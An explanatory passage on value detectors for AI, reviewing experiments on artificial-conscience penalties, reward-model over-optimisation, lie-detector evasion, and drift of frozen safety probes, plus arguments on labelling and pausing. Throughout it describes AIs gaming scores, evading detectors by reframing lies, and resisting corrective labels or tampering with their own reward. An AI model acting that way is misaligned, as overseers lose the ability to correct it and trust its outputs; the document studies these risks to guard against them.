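*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple threshold in 25 text adventure games, in which the player types commands and earns points for solving puzzles. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking the morally significant events, each with a severity from 1 to 3. When experts played the games, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent that pursued only points would learn to take some immoral actions.

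The agent used a language model to suggest commands and learned to estimate Q, the future points it could expect from each one. Its artificial conscience was a second language model, trained on the commonsense morality judgements in ETHICS. This model read each command as a sentence beginning with "I" and gave it an immorality score f. The agent then chose commands by an adjusted estimate:

Q′ = Q − 10 if f is above a threshold, and Q′ = Q otherwise

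A penalty of 10 was large enough to amount to a ban. In the table, immorality is the total severity of the agent's harmful acts in an episode of up to 100 commands.

| Agent | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty proportional to f | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Lower reward after an act with f above the threshold | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban on commands with f above the threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
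| Ban based on the annotators' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The ban reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. A proportional penalty did worse on both measures, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to noise in the model's scores. Lowering the reward after the act was also less effective, although it has the advantage that the consequences are known by then.

When the annotators' labels replaced the model's scores, the ban prevented nearly all the immoral acts. The hard part in these games was recognising immorality, since turning that recognition into behaviour was fairly easy. A second kind of detector might also have helped, because when Hendrycks and colleagues used a model trained on the ETHICS rankings of well-being, the figure for the most serious acts fell from 0.054 to 0.040, although overall immorality was higher than with the commonsense model (2.44).

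MACHIAVELLI is a larger collection of 134 text games in which the player chooses from a list of actions. Its labels cover deception, killing, power-seeking and other conduct. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, used ten of the games to compare two ways of steering an agent. The first, from the benchmark's creators, applies a penalty during training, much like the ban in the adventure games. The second leaves the trained agent alone and blends in a detector's preferences whenever the agent makes a choice:

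P(action) = (1 − α) × P(agent's choice) + α × P(detector's choice)

where α is the detector's share of the decision.

| Agent | Points | All violations (random play = 100) | Deception (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 142 |
| Penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 98 |
| Detector has half the say | 15.6 | 100 | 79 |
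| Detector has all the say | 11.9 | 95 | 65 |
| True labels have all the say | 13.1 | 82 | 34 |

Each agent in the last three rows tried to avoid one kind of violation. The deception column covers only the agents avoiding deception, and the other two columns are averages over agents with different targets.

The agent kept most of its points when the penalty was applied during training, probably because it had time to find other ways to earn them. Blending reduced deception further, but the agent lost about half its points. When the detector alone made the decision, the agent earned no more than random play because it was ignoring the game.

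Avoiding one kind of violation could also increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that agents which killed and injured less tended to deceive and spy more, and suggest this is because lying is often a milder alternative to violence in the games. An AI with a strict threshold for honesty and only a weak aversion to harm might instead hurt someone to avoid lying. Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the detectors to favour violations, which undid much of the effect of the training penalty, especially for deception and killing. A sign error in the code that combines the scores could therefore be disastrous.

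These results are encouraging for agents with limited options. The commands came from a small language model in the first experiment and from the games' writers in the second, and nobody designed them to score well on a detector. The agents in the adventure games also completed less than 4% of the story. A capable AI would make its own plans and compare far more of them.

### What a search does to errors

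Suppose the true values of plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The detector's score for each plan is the true value plus an independent error with the same spread:

score = true value + error

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring plan scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Since true value and error have the same spread, each contributes half of this on average, and the plan's true value is about 2.3.

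The detector's score for the chosen plan is 2.3 too high, even though its average error over all 1,000 plans is zero. A test on randomly chosen plans would show no bias. Searching is still worthwhile, because the chosen plan's true value, also 2.3, is much higher than an average plan's. With a perfect detector, the search would have found a plan worth 3.24.

The result changes if large errors are more common than under a bell curve. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 has an error of at least 10, and that these large errors vary widely in size and are unrelated to the plan's true value. Among a million plans, about 100 will have such an error, while hardly any will have a true value above 5. The plan with the largest error will almost certainly get the highest score, and its true value will be about average.

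| Plans considered | Best score, bell-curve errors | True value of that plan | True value of the top-scoring plan with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | About 0 |

In the last column, the AI does worse with a million plans than with ten. Value detectors could easily have errors of this kind, for instance if they have thousands of tiny weights that only a few strange plans activate together.

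The chosen plan will be worse than average if the detector overrates bad plans in particular. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which the score overrates some rare, low-quality outputs. Mild selection for high scores raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, but stronger selection settles on one of the overrated outputs, and the true reward falls towards 0.10.

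If designers average the scores of four detectors with independent errors, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans is worth about 2.9 instead of 2.3. But four detectors that learned from the same clips will share many of their errors, and averaging won't remove the shared errors.

The AI could instead choose at random from the top-scoring tenth of the plans. If the errors follow a bell curve, such a plan is worth only about 1.2 on average. But in the example with a million plans and rare large errors, the AI would have about a 0.1% chance of choosing a badly overrated plan, whereas an AI that always takes the highest score is almost certain to choose one.

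### Over-optimised reward models

Language models provide the best evidence of what happens when a system optimises a learned score. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Like a value detector, a reward model learns from human judgements, but it scores finished answers instead of thoughts.

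Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model to stand in for what people really want and optimised language models against a second, "proxy" reward model. They did this either by reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the best proxy score, which is the same kind of selection as in the calculation above. With enough optimisation, the gold score peaked and then fell.

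For reinforcement learning, a simple formula describes the gold score:

R = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the language model's behaviour has moved from where it started. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its slope is zero. At about 2.7 times that distance, the gold score has fallen back to its starting value, and further optimisation makes the language model worse than it was before training.

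Gao and colleagues found that larger language models performed better overall but gained less from optimisation, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, but this did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance.

The same formula fits some newer methods, which learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard and found that the formula had half the error of a simpler curve. It also tested a correction for answer length, a familiar shortcut feature. The correction didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

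In a more recent experiment, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using scores from checklists of what a good answer should contain, and tested it on a different medical benchmark. For about 240 steps, the training score and the gold score rose together. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

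The true reward doesn't always improve at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) rewarded a legal reasoning model for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The smoothed score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward stayed close to zero. Designers should expect roughly the same result from a value detector that has learned only shortcuts.

Researchers could see these peaks because they had a second, better score to compare with. The designers of a brain-like AI would have no such score for its plans. They could ask people to judge a sample of the highest-scoring plans, which would be much more informative than judging random ones, but only if people could tell which plans were good.

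More labels should allow more optimisation before the peak, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers should optimise with a given number of human comparisons. Collecting new judgements as the model changes can also help. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each retraining of the reward model slows over-optimisation less than the one before.

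### Training against a detector

The training itself may also make the detector less accurate. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that when a lie detector helps decide which answers a language model learns to prefer, the model may become honest or may learn to evade the detector. They also compared their detector's scores for different answers to one question. The scores depended mainly on whether the answer was true, but also on some irrelevant cues, which they could exploit by writing an answer by hand.

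A brain-like AI might be less prone to evade a detector by distorting its own concept of lying. In Byrnes's design, prediction errors, not valence, train the world-model, so the concept should remain intact even if thoughts that contain it are unpleasant. But valence does decide which thoughts last. If the AI can think of the same plan as "lying to my supervisor" or "keeping my supervisor calm", the second thought will persist after the first fades. With practice, the AI might seldom think of its lies as lies, and the detector would have nothing to respond to.

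Designers could look for this with a second detector that has no influence on valence, like those in Byrnes's monitoring group. The AI would have no direct incentive to choose plans that this detector rated well. However, if both detectors had learned from the same clips, a plan that fooled one would often fool the other. Discarding AIs until one passed the second detector's checks would also select for AIs that could fool it, as with the judges in Cannell's simboxes.

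### The child who wants a good evaluation

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should give up on any AI whose aim is to get high evaluations for its plans. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about plans that she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well.

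At first, the two versions of the boy act alike. But the boy who wants a good evaluation gradually learns how his mother's judgement works. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep the boy near the teacher get slightly better marks, and he starts to work a little less and hang around the gym more. Once he is far more intelligent than she is, he discovers that strange scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who simply wants to work hard has no reason to look for anything like this.

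Turner notes that a superintelligent planner searching a huge range of plans for the highest score would find ways to fool a detector even for goals easier than human values, such as petting dogs or planting flowers. He takes this as a sign that the design is the problem. He was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that could withstand an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator was somewhat more intelligent than the planner.

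He also considers some obvious repairs. With a cap on the score, the AI no longer has a reason to prefer an overrated plan to a good one, but he expects that many bad plans would reach the cap too. If the AI instead chooses at random from the top plans, designers must decide which plans to include and how high to set the cut-off, and he doubts that suitable settings exist if every possible plan is included.

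Whether this argument applies to value detectors depends on what the AI is trying to do. Turner objects to an agent that wants the high evaluation itself, not to someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. In Byrnes's design, the detector makes the thought of helping people attractive and the AI doesn't have to think about the detector, so the AI is more like the boy who wants to work hard.

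Byrnes thinks the distinction solves less than it seems to. Suppose a programmer wants an AI to make diamonds, and the AI comes to value them, but its idea of a diamond differs slightly from the programmer's. The AI may then find what it considers a brilliant new way to make diamonds, but the programmer thinks it has exploited a loophole. Byrnes argues that the planner and evaluator are still in conflict, but one of them is now outside the AI. He suggested that Turner's real objection was to simple evaluators that are never updated and have to judge an enormous range of plans. After they talked, Turner blamed most of their apparent disagreement on his own unclear writing.

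### Plans to tamper, and plans that merely score well

An AI that wanted high outputs could get them most easily by altering its own detectors. Byrnes answers that the AI would judge this plan by its current values, as it would a plan to deceive itself. If it considers rewiring its kindness detector to output 10 for everything, the existing detector will score that thought at about 0, because the thought doesn't involve anyone being helped. The output of 10 would come from a detector that doesn't exist yet, so it adds nothing to the plan's valence. If there is also a detector for tampering, the valence will be negative.

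Human behaviour gives some support to this argument. Someone who has never taken an addictive drug may avoid it because they don't want to become an addict, even though the drug would feel very rewarding. Some people with a drinking problem go further and take a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant. But the argument shouldn't entirely reassure designers. These people are using their present values to change what their brains will find rewarding, and an AI with slightly wrong values could likewise interfere with its own reward code, or resist people who tried to correct it.

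The argument also applies only to plans that the AI recognises as tampering. If a plan gets a high score because of an error in a detector, the AI will think it is a very good plan. This is why Byrnes worries about an AI that relentlessly optimises one abstract concept, such as human flourishing. Such an AI would have no other motive to stop it from carrying out the plan.

Several detectors with thresholds would rule out some of the overrated plans, and the detector for things an ethical human would plausibly do might help most. But the designers would have to choose how strict to make its threshold without knowing how large the detectors' errors were outside the labelled range. Byrnes has not found a way round this. In *My AGI safety research: 2025 review, ’26 plans*, he writes that both this type of plan and the one based on social instincts have severe problems that might not be solvable.

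## Whether to keep labelling or stop

In the first version of his scheme, Byrnes froze the detectors once the AI was ready for real work, and suggested that it might sometimes have to go back to labelled videos. He now sees a dilemma, which he describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* using an imagined system that labels what is honest or dishonest. If the detectors keep learning from the labels, the AI's motives will come to fit the labelling process, including its errors, and new technology will eventually create situations where the labels no longer match what the designers intended. If the detectors stop learning, the AI's concepts will keep changing as it discovers things, and the detectors' old weights will lose their meaning.

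The dilemma is a theoretical argument. Experiments on language models show how quickly a frozen probe can go out of date, but only for some kinds of change.

### Over-sculpting and under-sculpting

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes two kinds of learning that run throughout a person's life. One updates beliefs, as when you learn that the capital of Uganda is Kampala but want the same things as before. The other updates desires, as when you try a new activity, enjoy it and want to do it again. He thinks an AI has to keep updating its beliefs to get anything important done, but designers could slow or stop the updates to its desires. Over-sculpting means letting those updates run until the AI's desires fit the reward too well, and under-sculpting means stopping them too soon.

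An over-sculpted AI exploits mistakes in whatever it learns from. If human feedback is part of the reward, for example, the AI might kidnap people's families to force them to give good feedback. Even without coercion, continued labelling can spoil a value detector that was correct. Suppose a deception detector has the right weights, 1 on "I am lying" and 0 on "they will find out", and people keep labelling the AI's actions. They label each lie that fools them 0, which cuts the weight on "I am lying" by a quarter if the learning rate is 0.25. Five undetected lies in a row reduce that weight from 1 to 0.24.

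Byrnes gives several examples of desires that miss an update. He has always avoided cigarettes, so his brain has never learned to want them. This under-sculpting benefits him, but it can also be unwelcome, as in a phobia. If the idea of a spider sets off fear, the fear can confirm itself, and the person may still be afraid of harmless garden spiders after thousands of encounters. Byrnes's plan to give "human flourishing" a very high valence is an extreme case, because the designers would prevent any later desire from rivalling it.

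Stopping at the right moment would solve the problem only if the AI learned the intended motive before the faulty one, which Byrnes doubts in the case of honesty. Stopping early also makes the AI harder to predict, because it keeps whatever it happened to learn first. With an over-sculpted AI, designers can at least read the reward function and work out what would score well.

### Why stopping does not produce kindness

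Byrnes now sees less connection between pausing the updates and kindness than he once did. In one of his thought experiments, an all-powerful being called Omega offers him secret deals. On the first day, he can protect 100,000 people from HIV by putting a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye, and he accepts. By the tenth day, Omega is offering a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse if he vaporises a planet of happy aliens, and he refuses. An AI that kept gaining from small, unnoticed offences would instead learn that breaking rules unnoticed is generally a good idea.

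In 2025 he attributed part of the difference to a selective pause in learning. People learn compassion when others are physically present, because faces and voices set off innate circuits. When nobody is there, the learning stops but the compassion still works, so people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends.

In 2026 he wrote that he had overstated this connection. The aliens are protected because his reward depends on the right thing, which is whether he believes they are happy. Pausing updates only leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. The same must be true of value detectors. If a detector has learned to respond to looking honest rather than being honest, freezing it preserves that mistake.

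The selective pause still suggests letting the detectors learn only when the designers have good reason to trust the label. For example, the detectors would learn from a scene whose writer knows who is lying, but not from a conversation in which the AI has just persuaded its supervisor of something. This avoids some over-sculpting without freezing the detectors permanently.

This answer is incomplete. A commenter on the 2025 post objected that Byrnes's terms suggest a happy medium, and that an AI can have both problems at once. Suppose the AI gets refresher labels once a month from people who miss skilful lies. The detector slowly drifts away from the concept of lying between sessions, and each session trains it again to treat skilful lies as fine. Halving the number of sessions would make the drift worse and the mistraining milder, but no number of sessions would remove both.

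### Locking in values

Byrnes describes a related problem, the value drift dilemma. Unless designers lock in certain values, such as opposition to torture, they can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. But locking them in rules out moral growth and makes the AI brittle, so it may break when the world changes.

Labels record what people thought at a particular time. Another commenter on the 2025 post claimed almost nobody objected to slavery before the 18th century, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. Detectors trained on labels from 1700 and then frozen would have preserved that indifference. The commenter thought much of today's wider compassion came from culture and explicit reasoning, which some people absorbed so thoroughly that they now feel it. Byrnes replied that such moral movements still draw on innate feelings, mainly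 compassion. If he is right, an AI with only frozen detectors would lack the feelings that helped people revise their views.

The same commenter questioned whether people are good at extending their values to unfamiliar worlds. An ancient Egyptian would probably think modern morality had gone badly wrong, partly because we don't worship Ra. The only general solution the commenter could suggest was to freeze both the values and the concepts they depend on. But an AI with frozen concepts couldn't keep learning about the world, and Byrnes considers that learning essential.

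Byrnes finds both sides of each dilemma intuitively unacceptable, and says he kept ruling out one approach, switching to another, and ruling that out too. He has since concluded that the dilemmas are facts of life, since they would apply to humanity's future even if nobody could build such an AI. He tentatively prefers to keep updating rather than lock values in, partly because this is how people already live. He would also have the AI begin by working things out and advising people. This would delay only some of the changes it has to cope with, because he thinks hard philosophical thought can disrupt an AI's concepts even if nobody builds anything new.

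He hopes that the AI would use foresight to protect the values it considers important. A commenter on the 2026 post similarly suggested an AI that predicts where a change to itself would eventually lead. It could then reject a change that would end in torture, because it already thinks torture is bad. The difficulty is stopping it from also rejecting every change that would make it lose some arbitrary concept it started with.

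An AI with foresight can protect bad values as well as good ones. Byrnes imagines a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. An AI with slightly wrong goals would have the same reason to refuse a session of corrective labels. Byrnes points out that people often welcome changes in what they want and call it growing wiser, so resistance isn't inevitable. The commenter who raised the happy medium doubted that this would hold for an AI far more intelligent than any human, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. Labelling can continue only while the AI accepts it, and it is most needed if the AI's values have gone wrong.

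### How quickly a frozen detector ages

In separate studies, the neuroscientists Laura Driscoll and Carl Schoonover and their colleagues reported neural codes that change over days while behaviour stays stable, which is known as representational drift. Presumably, whatever reads these codes in the brain either relies on some feature that doesn't change or keeps relearning them, which a frozen detector can't do.

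For a detector that adds up weighted inputs, we can calculate the damage. Suppose that the pattern for lying scores 1 and then turns through an angle θ, towards directions in which the detector has no weight. Its score becomes

d = cos θ

which is 0.87 at 30°, 0.5 at 60° and 0 at 90°. A deception detector that ages like this fails silently, because it lets more and more lies through. A detector for things an ethical human would plausibly do fails noisily, because the AI begins to reject perfectly good plans.

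Language models let researchers measure this, since developers often train a model further and release the result as a new version. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' ranking scores on the main test changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. When all the patterns turn together, the probe's outputs all weaken, but their order can stay the same. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so a detector can still rank requests well after further training even if it has learned a shortcut.

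*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. The study tested four kinds of probe on two models after twelve kinds of update. Compressing a model's numbers to save memory lowered the ranking score by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases, while further training did so in 43% to 54%. In the table, which combines all the updates, "unusable" means a score below 0.70.

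| What the probe detects | Typical score before the update | Drop of at least 0.05 | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a model should refuse | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |

Probes that were less accurate at the start failed more often. Four probes are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern held, a detector for something subtle like manipulation would need more frequent attention than one for physical injury.

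These results may disagree partly because the probes read the model at different positions. Duan's probes read the last position of the prompt, where the model is about to respond, whereas Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship worked nearly as well when moved between versions, as long as they read the positions of the text itself. At the final position, even probes trained afresh on each version often did worse after the further training. If something similar holds for a brain-like AI, a detector should read the activity that represents a scene rather than activity closely tied to the AI's next action.

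A detector can also develop a serious fault while its ranking stays stable. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of harmless requests, then updated the model but not the probes. In 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet no ranking score in any of those comparisons moved by more than 0.0058. If an AI checked every step of a harmless 100-step plan and the errors were independent, that worst-case rise would cut the plan's chance of passing every check from 36% to practically zero. The AI's programmers might well loosen the cut-off when the detector only needed recalibrating.

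*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found more alarming results when it simulated drift by altering the inputs of safety classifiers. The classifiers failed sharply once the change reached about 1% to 2%, and their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. The paper argues that real updates could be worse than its simulation, but the probes that Tsatsos moved between real versions kept working after much larger changes, which suggests that the direction of a change matters more than its size.

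*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) comes closest to testing probes on a developing mind. It used snapshots of a language model taken during its original training. A probe trained at step 400,000 had a ranking score of 0.74 on the final model, at step 2,627,000, compared with 0.79 for a probe trained on the final model. But these probes predicted how well the model would do on tasks, which has little to do with values.

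These experiments mainly test whether a concept has moved. Duan found that probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of their accuracy, so the information was usually still there in a different form. Byrnes also worries that the concept itself will change. For example, the AI might learn enough psychology to distinguish a salesman who knows his claims are false from one who has talked himself into believing them. Its old concept of lying may have covered both, and realignment can't determine which of the new concepts should get the old one's weight.

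### Refresher labels

The simplest maintenance is to show the AI new labelled scenes at regular intervals. The right interval depends on how fast the concepts drift, so designers would have to measure the drift and adjust the interval to match. If the pattern for lying turned by 1° a week, its score would fall to about 0.62 after a year, but a session every eight weeks would keep the loss to about 1%. At 5° a week, the same schedule would let the score fall to 0.77 before each session.

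The researchers should test the detector on each session's clips before training it on them, because the training hides evidence of drift. They should also check how each session changes the detector's scores for older scenes in which the truth is known. If skilful lies score lower after a session, the detector is learning a mistake from the new labels.

Scriptwriters could still supply trustworthy labels for deception, but judgements of kindness depend on the labellers' own values. Kanwal and Tran argue that people's preferences are partly constructed through interaction, particularly with technologies that adapt to them, and that AI systems increasingly shape what people value. Someone who has worked with the AI every day for years would therefore be a poor choice for labelling kindness. People who have had little contact with it would be better, although they would become hard to find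 if everyone used it.

Letting a detector label scenes for itself whenever it is confident might save money, but it could gradually train the detector on its own errors, because drift can leave a classifier confidently wrong.

### A fixed set of reference scenes

If labels were given too early, the remedy is to replay the stored clips and refit the weights. The same procedure could also correct for a change in how the AI represents a concept, without anyone having to make new judgements.

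The evidence for this is good. In some cases, a probe can be repaired by comparing the old and new activity on the same examples, without using their labels. Duan repaired all 111 failed probes in one set of tests this way, counting a repair as successful if it recovered at least half the loss or brought the score above 0.70. A similar technique can transfer probes between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that this worked reasonably well on most datasets, but that probes for programming code and for human languages had to be retrained.

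But realignment doesn't necessarily fix the cut-off. With one common method, Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. Resetting the cut-off using stored harmless requests brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A quick check that estimates the false-alarm rate from stored requests caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A check based on ranking scores caught only 2%. An AI that never stops learning has no new versions to prompt an inspection, so designers could run a check like the first one every day and refit the detectors whenever it found a problem.

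A detector refitted to the reference scenes will do well on them, so designers would need to hold some back for testing. Even those could become unrepresentative, because an AI that has watched the same films hundreds of times may represent them as "the old test films" and think about them differently from everything else. A detector that scores well on held-back old scenes and badly on fresh ones would be a sign of this.

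The main advantage of stopping is that designers have to trust only the original labellers, who made their judgements before the AI could influence anyone. But stopping also locks in the values of that time. Designers could allow changes to old labels, provided that people record the reason for each change and can reverse it.

### Following a concept's relations

Every few months, engineers could repeat the switching test from the scratched-car example and move the detector's weight to whichever pattern now played the role of "is lying" in the AI's predictions. This would work even if every artificial neuron had changed function.

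The method would fail if two patterns shared the role or none had it. The salesman is an example of a shared role, because both kinds of false claim lead to angry customers, but he privately expects this with only one of them. Engineers would at least see that the concept had split. They would then need new labels from people who understood the distinction, and there might be fewer and fewer of these people as the AI's concepts became more sophisticated. Nobody has tested this method on value detectors.

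### Pausing when labels and detectors disagree

Finally, designers could keep the detectors fixed, compare them regularly with fresh human labels, and stop the AI from acting if the disagreement rose well above its usual level. Suppose the detectors and the labels normally disagree on 3% of scenes, and people label 200 new scenes every week. That would typically produce about six disagreements a week. If 12 or more triggered a pause, there would be roughly one false alarm a year. If the disagreement rate rose to 10%, the chance of a pause in the first week would be about 98%.

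When the detector and the new labels disagree, either could be wrong, so the designers shouldn't automatically retrain the detector to match the labels. They could compare both with the reference scenes.

| What the comparison finds | Likely cause | Whose labels to use next |
|---|---|---|
| New labellers agree with the old labels, but the detector doesn't | The detector has aged | The original labellers' |
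| The detector agrees with the old labels, but new labellers don't | Moral views have changed, or the AI has influenced people | Those of people with little contact with the AI, until the cause is clear |
| All three agree on old scenes, but people and the detector disagree on new ones | The situations are new | Those of people who know the facts of each scene |

In the second case, a panel might decide after long discussion that the new view was an improvement, as the rejection of slavery was. It would be much harder to tell whether the AI had steered the discussion.

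The check also can't detect errors that the labellers and the detector share. If the AI's lies had become too subtle for both, the weekly comparison would still show close agreement.

Pauses would also be expensive, and with rival groups perhaps only months behind, a company would be under pressure to blame every alarm on bad labels and carry on. It would be safer to decide before the AI starts work who can order a pause and who can end it, and to give both powers to people who wouldn't profit from a quick restart.
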